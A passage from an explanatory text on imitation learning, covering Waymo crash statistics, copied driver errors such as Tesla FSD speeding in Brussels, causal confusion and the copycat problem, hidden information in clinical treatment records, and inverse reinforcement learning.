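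The upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate, by the rule of three, is 3 per 50 million miles, or one per 17 million. That is 2.7 times the human rate. Human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance and have a 33% chance of having none. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes is therefore weak evidence that its cars cause fewer deaths.

To show with 95% confidence that their fatal crash rate is below that of human drivers, the cars would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash, even one that another driver caused, would raise the requirement to about 215 million miles. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 136 million miles is 6.8 million hours, about 15 times the driving that Baniodeh and colleagues used for training. The calculation also assumes that the system does not change. After a major software update, the earlier miles count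 only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. By its own count, they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 and human drivers would have had about 58. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide usable evidence sooner.

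### What Waymo's crash record can and cannot show

Less severe crashes are common enough for 50 million miles to give a clear result. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

Deciding which crashes to count was hard because companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road safety regulator, while people never report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents that met their other criteria would have given a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure. They included doubtful cases, which made the comparison less favourable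 to Waymo. Without those cases, its rate would have been 0.5 per million miles.

The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower overall, partly because almost half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

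The study is good evidence that the whole service had fewer crashes than the average driver in these areas, but it does not isolate the effect of learning from demonstrations. The service also relies on costly sensors and on staff who can assist the cars remotely. The cars drive only on roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo may also refine its software with reinforcement learning after imitation, and the research model that Baniodeh and colleagues describe may not be the one in the cars.

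The driving conditions differed too. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways in this period, and although Teoh and colleagues removed motorways from the human figures, they could not match the remaining roads exactly. Roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A car could beat that average just by staying attentive, without having learned anything special from expert drivers.

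To isolate the effect of imitation learning, a study would have to keep the cars, sensors, maps and routes the same and change only how the planner is trained. Seyam and colleagues made comparisons of this kind in simulation.

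## When the expert is wrong or experts disagree

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct, so a policy can be unsafe because it accurately copied its experts' mistakes. Large driving datasets make this likely because they record whoever was driving, skilled or not.

### Skill, consistency and adherence

Expert quality has three parts. *Skill* is how well the expert achieves the task's aim. *Consistency* is how little the expert's actions vary for the same observation. *Adherence* is how closely the expert follows the rules the system should obey, such as a speed limit.

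A demonstrator can have skill, consistency or adherence to the rules or task without having all three. A commuter who drives smoothly through a 30 km/h zone at 44 km/h every morning is skilled and consistent but breaks the speed limit. A learner who obeys every sign but always brakes too late lacks only skill. The helicopter pilot whom Abbeel and colleagues recorded was highly skilled and flew the manoeuvres the team asked for, but was inconsistent, with flaws that differed from flight to flight.

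A program serving as the expert is usually more consistent than a person, because it computes the same action from the same input unless someone adds randomness. For years, researchers had few public datasets of human demonstrations for studying this difference. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared six algorithms that learn only from recorded data on five simulated and three real tasks. They used datasets of varying quality, which they released. They concluded that algorithms could learn multi-stage tasks from human demonstrations that were beyond the reinforcement learning of the time. Zeng and colleagues' later comparison of human and program experts shows why results from one kind of expert may not apply to the other.

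### What cloning does with a bad minority

Suppose a traffic light turns amber while there is still time to stop, and 90% of the recorded drivers brake at 3 m/s² while 10% accelerate through at 1 m/s². A policy trained with squared error predicts the mean, which is braking at 2.6 m/s². A car braking at this rate from 15 m/s would stop almost six metres past the line.

A policy trained with negative log-likelihood learns to stop with probability 0.9 and accelerate with probability 0.1. If it samples from these probabilities, it makes the drivers' mistake as often as they did, accelerating through one such light in ten. If it always takes the most probable action, it stops every time.

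The loss is lower for a policy that copies the mistake. The policy that accelerates 10% of the time has an average loss of 0.33. A safer policy that accelerates only 1% of the time has a loss of 0.47, and one that never accelerates has an infinite loss. An open-loop test on other recordings of the same drivers would rank the policies in the same order.

Whether a policy learns to act badly in a situation depends on the share of bad demonstrations in that situation, not in the whole dataset. Speeding might make up 1% of all recorded driving even if 60% of drivers speed on a certain kind of wide, empty street. On those streets, a policy that takes the most probable action would speed every time, more often than the drivers it learned from.

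### Unsafe driving in a public dataset

*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of drivers breaking traffic rules in NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recordings of real city driving. A driver in Singapore goes the wrong way in the opposite lane, and another in Las Vegas turns left against a traffic light.

The team also picked out the test scenes in which the human driver scored below 80 out of 100 on the benchmark's newer measure, which combines collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort. Human drivers averaged 50.0 in these scenes and 90.3 over the whole test set, so the low-scoring scenes can make up at most about a fifth of the set. In them, the drivers averaged 70.4 for obeying traffic lights and 46.2 for lane keeping.

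A low score does not always mean dangerous driving. Lian and colleagues set the threshold at 85 on the benchmark's older measure. The drivers below it had perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and lost most of their points for slow progress, which may have been sensible caution.

The team's system, PaIR-Drive, has a second network that learns by reinforcement learning to adjust a planned path. When the researchers gave this network the human drivers' paths, the average score in the low-scoring scenes rose from 50.0 to 60.8, and the average over the whole test set rose from 90.3 to 91.9. Some improvement was to be expected, because the network was trained on rewards for much the same qualities that the benchmark measures. But the traffic-light score rose only to 77.5, and one of the comfort scores fell.

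The benchmark can also fail to penalize errors that a planner copies from the human driver. Its newer measure includes a "human filter", which excludes any part of the score on which the recorded driver got zero. This is reasonable if the zero comes from a faulty map, but a planner that copies a driver who ran a red light may also lose no points.

### Tesla's driver assistance in Belgium

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does most of the driving while a person watches and stays responsible. On 24 September 2026, johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, published a Belgian study of the system, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). The study drew wide press coverage that November, including Woodard's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (2026).

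The tests took three days in July and covered about 400 km, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). In the Brussels region, the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h road segments, and its average speed on those segments was 44 km/h. johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die if hit at 44 km/h as at 30. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, the car went too fast in 42% of cases. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids this. Otherwise, it was generally cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

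The study does not show that imitation caused these faults, though copying drivers who speed is one possible explanation. In September, Tesla released its own study, in which it said that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. Cars could match traffic because they imitate ordinary drivers or because engineers programmed them to keep up.

The speeding may have another cause. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car's display showed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones, often 50 km/h just after the system had correctly recognised a 30 km/h sign. If the car drove at 44 km/h because it was using 50 km/h as the limit, it was misapplying a rule. According to johanna.be, this fault contributes to the speeding.

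The speed margin setting may also have played a part. Until November, FSD in Europe could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority then approved a cap of 10%. Drivers choose the margin themselves, and under the new rules it resets to zero each time the car starts, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026).

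The overtaking could also be a result of external shift rather than a copied bad habit. Passing a slow cyclist is legal on most streets, so a policy trained mainly on other kinds of street could overtake on a cycle street without ever having copied a lawbreaker. Some of the system's other faults are clearly not human ones. A tester at the University of Queensland (2026) found that FSD began weaving almost every time it approached a small local bridge that people drive over without thinking.

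Repeating the Brussels tests with the margin at zero would show whether the setting mattered. If the car still went too fast where it displayed the correct limit, imitation would become a more likely cause. Tesla would have to confirm this by training a second version without the speeding drivers' data and comparing the two on the same streets.

### When experts disagree

Regulators and safety experts disagree on how fast a car should drive in a 30 km/h zone. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that Germany's transport ministry accepts up to 10% above the limit because small excesses can help traffic flow. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) called on the EU to reject Tesla's speed offset function altogether. Member states may vote on approving the system on 15 December, according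 to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). A car driving at 33 km/h would meet the ministry's standard but not ETSC's, and recordings of drivers can't settle which one it should follow.

In a dataset, disagreement between experts looks much like the fork in the road, where an engineer can let the policy take either road. But when experts disagree, the engineer may have to choose a side.

Evidence can settle some disagreements between experts. If two driving instructors disagree about whether to brake or swerve for a dog, crash records or a good simulator could show which causes fewer injuries. If they disagree about how long to wait behind a cyclist, they may be weighing delay against the cyclist's comfort differently, and then somebody has to decide how much each matters. Experts can also appear to disagree because one noticed something missing from the record.

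If engineers record which expert gave each demonstration, they can train a separate policy for each expert, as Bain and Sammut's team did. Each policy then has less training data, and someone must still decide which policy to use.

### Filtering, weighting and labelled mistakes

Filtering out bad demonstrations before training works only if someone can recognise them. Speeding is easy to find if the map has the right speed limits, but poor judgement is not. A filter that removes only runs that end in a crash keeps those in which the driver took a risk and did not crash. If accelerating through a late amber light causes a crash once in 1,000 times, the filter keeps the other 999 runs.

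A strict filter that removes every run containing a mistake also removes the recoveries that a cloned policy must learn from to correct its own mistakes. Where the recording allows it, it is better to cut out the mistake and keep the recovery.

Weighting keeps all the data but counts some of it less:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Giving a weight of 0.1 to the drivers who accelerated at the amber light and 1 to the others would reduce the learned probability of accelerating from 10% to 1.1%. The weights can come from estimates of confidence in each demonstration, or from a network that learns to tell expert demonstrations from ordinary ones. *Learning to Discern* (2023) uses preference learning, in which people judge which of two demonstrations is better.

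Every such method depends on the weights measuring the right quality. Weighting by skill would favour the commuter who drives smoothly at 44 km/h. Weighting by agreement with other drivers is sound only if the majority is right, and would penalise the one person who keeps to the limit on a street where everyone else speeds.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that a single number gives little information about what went wrong. They start with a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality. A hand-designed program labels each recorded action in words, describing the progress so far, whether the action is good, and how to correct the movement. A language model then learns to produce these labels from the state and the action. Training penalizes the policy if its own action makes the expert's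 label less likely than the expert's action does.

This method beat earlier imitation and offline RL methods on eight control tasks, including parking a car. It needs someone to mark which demonstrations are expert, though Yang and colleagues report that it still works when the expert set is imperfect. It also needs a program that can detect what makes an action bad. Such a program is fairly easy to write for putting a lid on a box, but much harder to write for detecting discourteous driving at a busy junction.

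### Treating demonstrations as acceptable

People often settle for behaviour that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a method that assumes each demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, but not necessarily the best possible.

The designer lists features of a run that should be low. For a simulated lunar lander, these might be the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. The training penalty compares the imitator's run with a demonstration, feature by feature:

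penalty = Σₖ max(0, αₖ [fₖ(imitator) − fₖ(demonstration)] + 1)

Here fₖ is the value of feature k, and αₖ sets the margin by which the imitator must beat the demonstration. If the demonstration landed 50 cm from the centre of the pad and α is 0.1 per centimetre, the penalty for distance is zero when the imitator lands within 40 cm of the centre. A total penalty of zero guarantees that the demonstrator would accept the run, however they weight the features, as long as they never prefer higher values.

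Once the imitator clearly beats a poor demonstration, that demonstration no longer adds to the penalty, so training concentrates on the best demonstrations. Shah and colleagues tested the method on human and synthetic demonstrations. They report that it had much higher rates of guaranteed acceptability than existing methods and competitive scores on the tasks' true rewards.

The guarantee depends on what the demonstrator would accept, so it allows speeding if the demonstrator habitually speeds. If the designer lists travel time but forgets the speed limit, the method will produce driving that is even faster than the speeding driver's. If the designer lists both, the guarantee cannot be met, because no run can improve on the speeding driver's time while also speeding less. On a 600-metre street, for example, slowing from 44 km/h to 30 km/h increases travel time from 49 to 72 seconds.

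### Can an imitator beat its teacher?

An imitator may do better than its teachers, although people sometimes claim it never can. Shah and colleagues state that behaviour cloning can't outperform the demonstrators except by making the best possible predictions under its own loss. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average action, which may be better than any individual's action.

Suppose n drivers meet the same situation. Each one's speed differs from the right speed by a shared bias b plus an independent random slip of typical size σ. The typical (root-mean-square) errors are then

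one driver: √(b² + σ²)

average of n drivers: √(b² + σ²/n)

If drivers' speed errors are independent and typically 6 km/h, the average of 100 drivers is typically off by 0.6 km/h. If all the drivers also tend to go 8 km/h too fast, a single driver is typically off by 10 km/h and the average by 8.0 km/h. Adding more drivers would not reduce the average's error below 8 km/h, because they share the same bias.

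Bain and Sammut's smooth autopilots fit this account. Abbeel and colleagues' helicopters partly fit it, but they also relied on a model of how the aircraft responds.

Averaging works only if the experts' mistakes are independent and centred on the right action. Drivers at the end of a long shift may all react late, and averaging won't remove that shared bias. Averaging also fails where there are two right actions, as at the fork.

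Removing a bias that experts share requires information from outside their demonstrations, such as a speed limit, a reward, labelled mistakes or an assumption about how people's choices depart from their goals. Hassouna and colleagues' grid controller used simulation to outperform its expert, and PaIR-Drive used a reward to improve on human paths. A system given the correct rule can still misapply it, as the Tesla in Brussels did when it recognised 30 km/h signs but displayed a limit of 50 km/h.

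## Shortcuts and hidden information

A policy can fail even when every demonstration is correct, because the learner may link the expert's actions to the wrong cause. In a *shortcut*, the data include the cue the expert used, but the learner relies on another cue that is correlated with it. With *hidden information*, the cue the expert used was never recorded, so the learner has to rely on recorded cues that are correlated with it.

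### Why an extra input can make a policy worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates shortcuts with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and another receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking accurately. On the road, the network without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light stays off until someone brakes, so the network doesn't brake. Researchers call this failure *causal confusion*.

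Suppose the driver brakes in 5% of all frames. In the records, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If a mechanic wired the light to stay on permanently, the driver would still brake in only 5% of frames, which the notation of causal inference expresses as

P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.05

where "do" means that someone sets the light from outside. Behaviour cloning estimates the first probability. A policy that relies only on real causes would also get the second one right.

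Adding the brake light as an input can do harm, even though the network could ignore it. Training makes the network rely on inputs that lower the loss, and the light predicts braking better than a distant pedestrian does. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because the light and the braking occur together there too.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks with computer-generated demonstrations. They gave some policies the previous action as an extra input. In the video game Pong, this input was a number in the corner of the screen. The Pong policy with the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them.

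### The copycat problem

In a real car, speed can mislead a policy in the same way as the brake light. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a camera records ten frames a second. The driver stays put in 299 of the 300 frames and pulls away in the last. A policy that stays put whenever the car's speed is zero matches the driver's action in 99.7% of these frames but never leaves the light. If the policy instead samples its actions at the recorded frequencies, it pulls away after 30 seconds on average, whatever the colour of the light.

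The same shortcut makes a moving car brake late. In the crossing example, a policy that repeats the previous action matches 59 of the driver's 60 braking frames but never starts to brake.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) calls the stopped-car failure the *inertia problem*. In the CARLA simulator, the trained policies stopped too often and had difficulty restarting. The expert was a program that obeyed the traffic rules and avoided every obstacle, so bad driving in the demonstrations cannot explain the fault. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the broader name *copycat problem* for policies that learn to repeat the previous action.

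Driving researchers had seen the problem as early as 2006, before the two 2019 papers explained it in causal terms. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a result from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policy that also received the car's past positions had a 16% lower error score on held-out recordings. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 units against 269), needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3), and collided nearly twice as often, though the collision counts varied widely.

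*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that rejects the causal explanation and attributes the failure to policy-induced shift. The two explanations are compatible in the brake-light example. The network learns the shortcut because the light and the braking coincide in the data, and the shortcut fails because the policy's own behaviour determines when the light comes on once the policy is driving.

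### Weakening a shortcut

Covering the dashboard removes nothing a driving policy needs, but the policy does need the car's speed as an input. Codevilla and colleagues point out that without it, the policy cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. Past observations can be equally necessary. For example, *BPP* (2026) uses seven robot tasks that a policy can complete only with access to earlier frames.

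Codevilla and colleagues therefore kept the speed input and also trained the same image-processing network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages the network to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights, curves and free space. *GABRIL* (2025) instead guides the network's attention with records of where people looked. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian has probably looked at the pedestrian, although drivers also glance at the speedometer.

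De Haan and colleagues used experiments to find which inputs a policy should use. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, too many to train a separate policy for each. They instead trained one network on random subsets, ran it with different subsets, and used regression on the total scores to estimate which inputs helped. On two simple control tasks, a few tens of runs were enough to identify the previous action as a false cue and recover most of the lost performance. Randomly hiding inputs during training, without the trial runs, helped less. For a car, the trial runs would have to be done in a simulator because some candidate policies would ignore pedestrians.

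### An open driving recipe

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026), by the research group KE:SAI, describes a training procedure designed to prevent two shortcuts in driving. The group trained a network with 68 million weights on about 1,800 hours of public recordings of human driving. Training took less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The two shortcuts use the vehicle's measured speed and *target points*, which mark the intended route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. Target points show which branch to take at a fork, but following them is easier than interpreting the camera image, so policies can learn to steer towards a point even when it lies off the road.

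The procedure adds these inputs in stages:

1. In pretraining, the network receives neither speed nor target points. It learns to map the road and locate objects from camera images.
2. In midtraining, a planner receives the network's output and the car's speed, and learns to drive without target points.
3. In posttraining, the planner also receives target points, while the image-processing part of the network stays fixed.

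Even in the last stage, the training program drops each target point with a probability of 91%. All three are missing in about 75% of the examples (0.91³), so the planner must choose a path from the scene and its speed. It receives all three points in fewer than one example in 1,000.

KE:SAI reports more than 50 experiments, including the failures. With the same amount of computation, adding target points only in the last stage worked better than providing them from the start. This comparison does not test whether withholding the speed reading prevents late braking.

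KE:SAI also reports that its experiments showed the value of the high dropout rate, a diffusion planner that can choose between branches, and a second camera image from one second earlier. A single image shows no motion, so without the earlier one the planner would have to infer how the scene is changing from the car's speed. But the earlier image may also reveal the car's own previous action, the kind of cue de Haan and colleagues warn about. Adding it is therefore safe only if the network learns to use it to judge how other road users are moving.

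On six benchmarks, the finished policy performed about as well as the best published policies that learned only by imitating human driving and were not tuned for a particular benchmark. In the AlpaSim simulator, it beat NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which was trained on 80,000 hours of data. About seven hours of KE:SAI's training data came from AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have helped. The two systems also differ in many other ways, so the result does not show how much of the advantage came from avoiding shortcuts.

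### A bedside sign missing from the chart

Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics to patients with blotchy skin, a sign of poor circulation that can accompany a severe infection. Nobody enters the skin's appearance in the chart. Nurses also notice when a patient looks unwell, and they take the temperature again within the hour. They do this for 90% of patients with blotchy skin and 10% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 patients have blotchy skin, the chart contains:

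| | Antibiotics | No antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Second temperature reading | 180 | 80 |
| No second reading | 20 | 720 |

The doctor gave antibiotics to 69% of the 260 patients with a second reading and 3% of those without one. A cloned policy that takes the most probable action therefore treats everyone with a second reading and no one else, and would learn the same rule from a million charts from the same hospital. It agrees with the doctor on 90% of patients, but gives antibiotics to 80 who did not need them and misses 20 who did.

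Unlike in the brake light example, removing the misleading input does not help here. Without the second reading, the policy has only the overall treatment rate of 20%, so it treats nobody and misses all 200 patients who need treatment. The reading is a useful stand-in for the skin as long as nurses keep their habits. If the ward installs monitors that log a second reading for everyone, the policy treats all 1,000 patients, 800 of them needlessly.

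A sign can also be in the record but measured inaccurately. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) covers this case, as well as measurements, such as laboratory results, that arrive after the expert has acted. Suppose a doctor adjusts a dose in proportion to a patient's true blood value, and random error makes up half the variance of the recorded value. A policy that fits the best straight line to these records will adjust the dose by only half as much per unit of the recorded value. If the hospital later buys an accurate instrument, the policy will still make only half the adjustment that the doctor would.

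### Learning from clinicians' decisions

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies behaviour cloning to treatment records for rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It estimates p(Aₜ | Sₜ), the probability that clinicians choose treatment Aₜ for a patient whose recorded history is Sₜ. Statisticians call this propensity estimation. If clinicians also used information missing from Sₜ, the estimate averages over patients who have the same recorded history but whom clinicians could distinguish.

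*Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) examines real antibiotic decisions in 8,685 intensive-care stays. Each record combines a table of measurements with clinical notes written before treatment. Clinicians gave antibiotics within the chosen time window in 18.5% of stays, and 12.0% of patients died in hospital after that window. A policy that never gave antibiotics would therefore agree with the clinicians in 81.5% of stays, so a high rate of agreement would be weak evidence of a good policy.

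The study learns from outcomes as well as from clinicians' choices, and factors linked to both can distort its results. Fever, a fast heartbeat and low blood pressure make clinicians more likely to prescribe antibiotics, and are also linked to a higher risk of death. Unless the analysis accounts for these signs, antibiotics can appear to cause deaths that the illness caused. The study warns that other such factors may be missing from the records. If so, a model that imitates clinicians could learn the wrong reasons for treating, and one that learns from outcomes could misjudge whether the treatment works.

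*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) reproduces the problem in a simulation, where the hidden factor is known. A simulated doctor chooses among three levels of treatment over nine hours. The record lists each patient's severity on a four-level scale but omits another risk factor. The doctor may treat high-risk patients more aggressively than low-risk patients with the same recorded severity.

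Clinical notes may contain some of the missing reasons. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) says that a medical note, as a legal document, should in theory contain a complete justification for the treatment plan, but it also says that many decisions about statins, which lower cholesterol, depend on factors that the record omits or captures poorly.

Another way to find missing reasons is to ask the clinicians. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes showing them pairs of patients who look alike in the record but received different treatment. In the antibiotics example, a doctor might see two patients with second temperature readings, only one of whom received antibiotics, and explain that the treated patient's skin was blotchy. The hospital could then start recording blotchy skin. The choice of pairs matters, because if the treated patient also had a worse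 recorded severity score, the doctor might cite only the score. The method leaves treatment decisions unchanged, but it depends on doctors remembering their real reasons.

### What experts see and sensors miss

Driving programs that serve as experts are often designed to use information the learner lacks. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2026) studied simulated experts that receive data on objects hidden behind obstacles and on what other vehicles are about to do. Such an expert may brake for a pedestrian behind a parked van when the learner's camera shows only the van. The learner might then brake at every parked van, or treat the braking as noise.

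When the expert is a program, engineers can restrict it to what the learner can perceive. In a talk listed in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger, one of Nguyen's co-authors, reports that this restriction, together with more closely spaced target points, sharply reduced driving infractions. Engineers cannot stop a human driver from hearing a siren, but they can fit the car with a microphone so that the learner can detect it too.

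### Which faults more data can cure

More demonstrations can weaken a shortcut if they include enough cases in which the false cue and the real one point to different actions. If a driving network has learned to keep its current speed, thousands of extra departures from traffic lights would give it more examples of a stationary car starting to move, while another thousand hours on an open motorway would mostly reinforce the shortcut.

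If the shortcut always matches the expert's action, more data of the same kind won't remove it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a robot controller that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs. Engineers have to break the link between the input and the target themselves, by removing or changing the input or by testing what happens when the policy acts on it. When the expert used information that the policy lacks, such a test can reveal that the policy's substitute for it is unreliable, but only a new sensor or a fuller record can supply the missing information.

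The copycat problem can appear as soon as the policy drives, even on familiar roads, while other shortcuts appear only under external shift. Geiger describes Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired routes in CARLA that tests driving policies with 30 unfamiliar objects and 70 new scenarios. Leading policies performed much worse on the unfamiliar versions. Some repeated memorised avoidance manoeuvres, and some ignored new obstacles.

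Hidden information can be harder to detect by testing. In the antibiotics example, a trial at the original hospital would show the same 10% disagreement with the doctor as the old charts, but not what happens when nurses or monitors take readings differently. A hospital that adopts such a policy therefore needs to recheck it whenever its measurement routines change, even if its patients and treatments stay the same.

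## Inferring the expert's goals and limits

A cloned policy copies the expert's actions, so it can fail when the right action changes, even if the expert's goal stays the same. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the goal instead, so that the system can choose new actions when conditions change.

### Why goals may carry over better than actions

In the crossing example, the drivers started braking 45 metres away because braking at 2.5 m/s² from 15 m/s would stop them in that distance. If snow limits braking to 1.5 m/s², a cloned policy that starts braking at the same point enters the crossing at 34 km/h. A system could instead learn that the drivers want to stop before the line without braking harder than necessary. If it also knows how much grip the snow gives, it can calculate that it needs 75 metres and start braking earlier than any recorded driver did.

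Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 method on this idea. They call the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but they describe this as an assumption of reinforcement learning (RL), not a finding.

Abbeel and Ng's first experiment supports the claim that rewards are succinct. It used a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried a reward. A policy has to specify an action for each of the 16,384 cells, whereas the reward takes only 64 numbers. IRL came close to the expert's score with far fewer demonstrations than three methods that learned actions directly. However, the expert was a program that followed the best possible policy, and IRL used an exact model of how each move worked, which the other methods did not. Every method was also tested in the grid where it had learned, so the experiment did not test transfer.

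### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k features of the state, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w · φ(s)

The designer chooses the features φ, and the weights w are unknown. Adding up the features over a run, with the discount factor γ, gives a policy's expected feature totals:

μ(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

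The policy's expected total reward is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature totals earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. If the totals differ by a distance of at most ε, the expected rewards also differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

This means that a learner can match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's weights. The algorithm works as follows:

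1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use RL to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its feature totals and return to step 2.

The result is a set of policies. The designer can pick one by inspection, or the system can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average totals match the expert's. Drawing at random can be dangerous if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features. For example, if the expert always leaves 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, a system that leaves 0.5 metres on half of its runs and 2.5 metres on the other half has the same average distance.

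Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number of demonstrations is enough, where δ is the accepted chance of failure:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

This formula does not depend on the number of states, unlike Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for behaviour cloning. With 15 features, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of one tenth of the highest possible total, it gives about 19,000 demonstrations.

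In practice, Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer. They simulated a motorway on which the car always drove at 25 m/s, faster than the other traffic, and could only choose a lane or leave the road. The 15 features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. In the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, the demonstrator had none and the learned policy was in a collision 0.01% of the time. In the "nasty" style, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in a collision 11.7% of the time. The learned policy reached 13.3%, so the method learns a harmful goal as readily as a good one.

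Most, but not all, of the inferred weights were sensible. In another style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The algorithm gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81 but also gave collisions a small positive weight of 0.009, although the demonstrator was not trying to cause any. Abbeel and Ng point out that their guarantee depends on matching the features, not on recovering the true reward, so it covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. The argument for transfer to other environments requires the weights to be right.

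### From choices to rewards

Many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that is least committed to any particular path while still matching the expert's totals. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, a path ζ then has the probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

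where f_ζ contains the path's feature totals, θ contains the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward.

Suppose an expert can take a safe route or a risky one, and takes the safe one nine times in ten. Dividing the two probabilities cancels Z:

P(safe) / P(risky) = exp(R_safe − R_risky) = 9

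R_safe − R_risky = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The figure of 2.2 has no natural unit, but it becomes meaningful when compared with the figure for another choice. If one of two equally safe routes is ten minutes faster, and the same expert takes it nine times in ten, then the extra safety is worth ten minutes to that expert.

A few observations give only a rough estimate of the difference. If the expert took the safe route on nine of ten recorded trips, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 4.3. With 90 safe trips out of 100, the interval narrows to between 1.5 and 2.9. If the expert took the safe route every time, the best-fitting difference is infinite, so the algorithm needs a rule that keeps the weights small.

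For larger problems, the algorithm finds the weights step by step, each time raising the weight of any feature whose total is higher in the expert's runs than the current weights predict. With all weights at zero, it would predict the safe route half the time. The expert takes that route 90% of the time, so the weight on safety rises until the prediction is also 90%.

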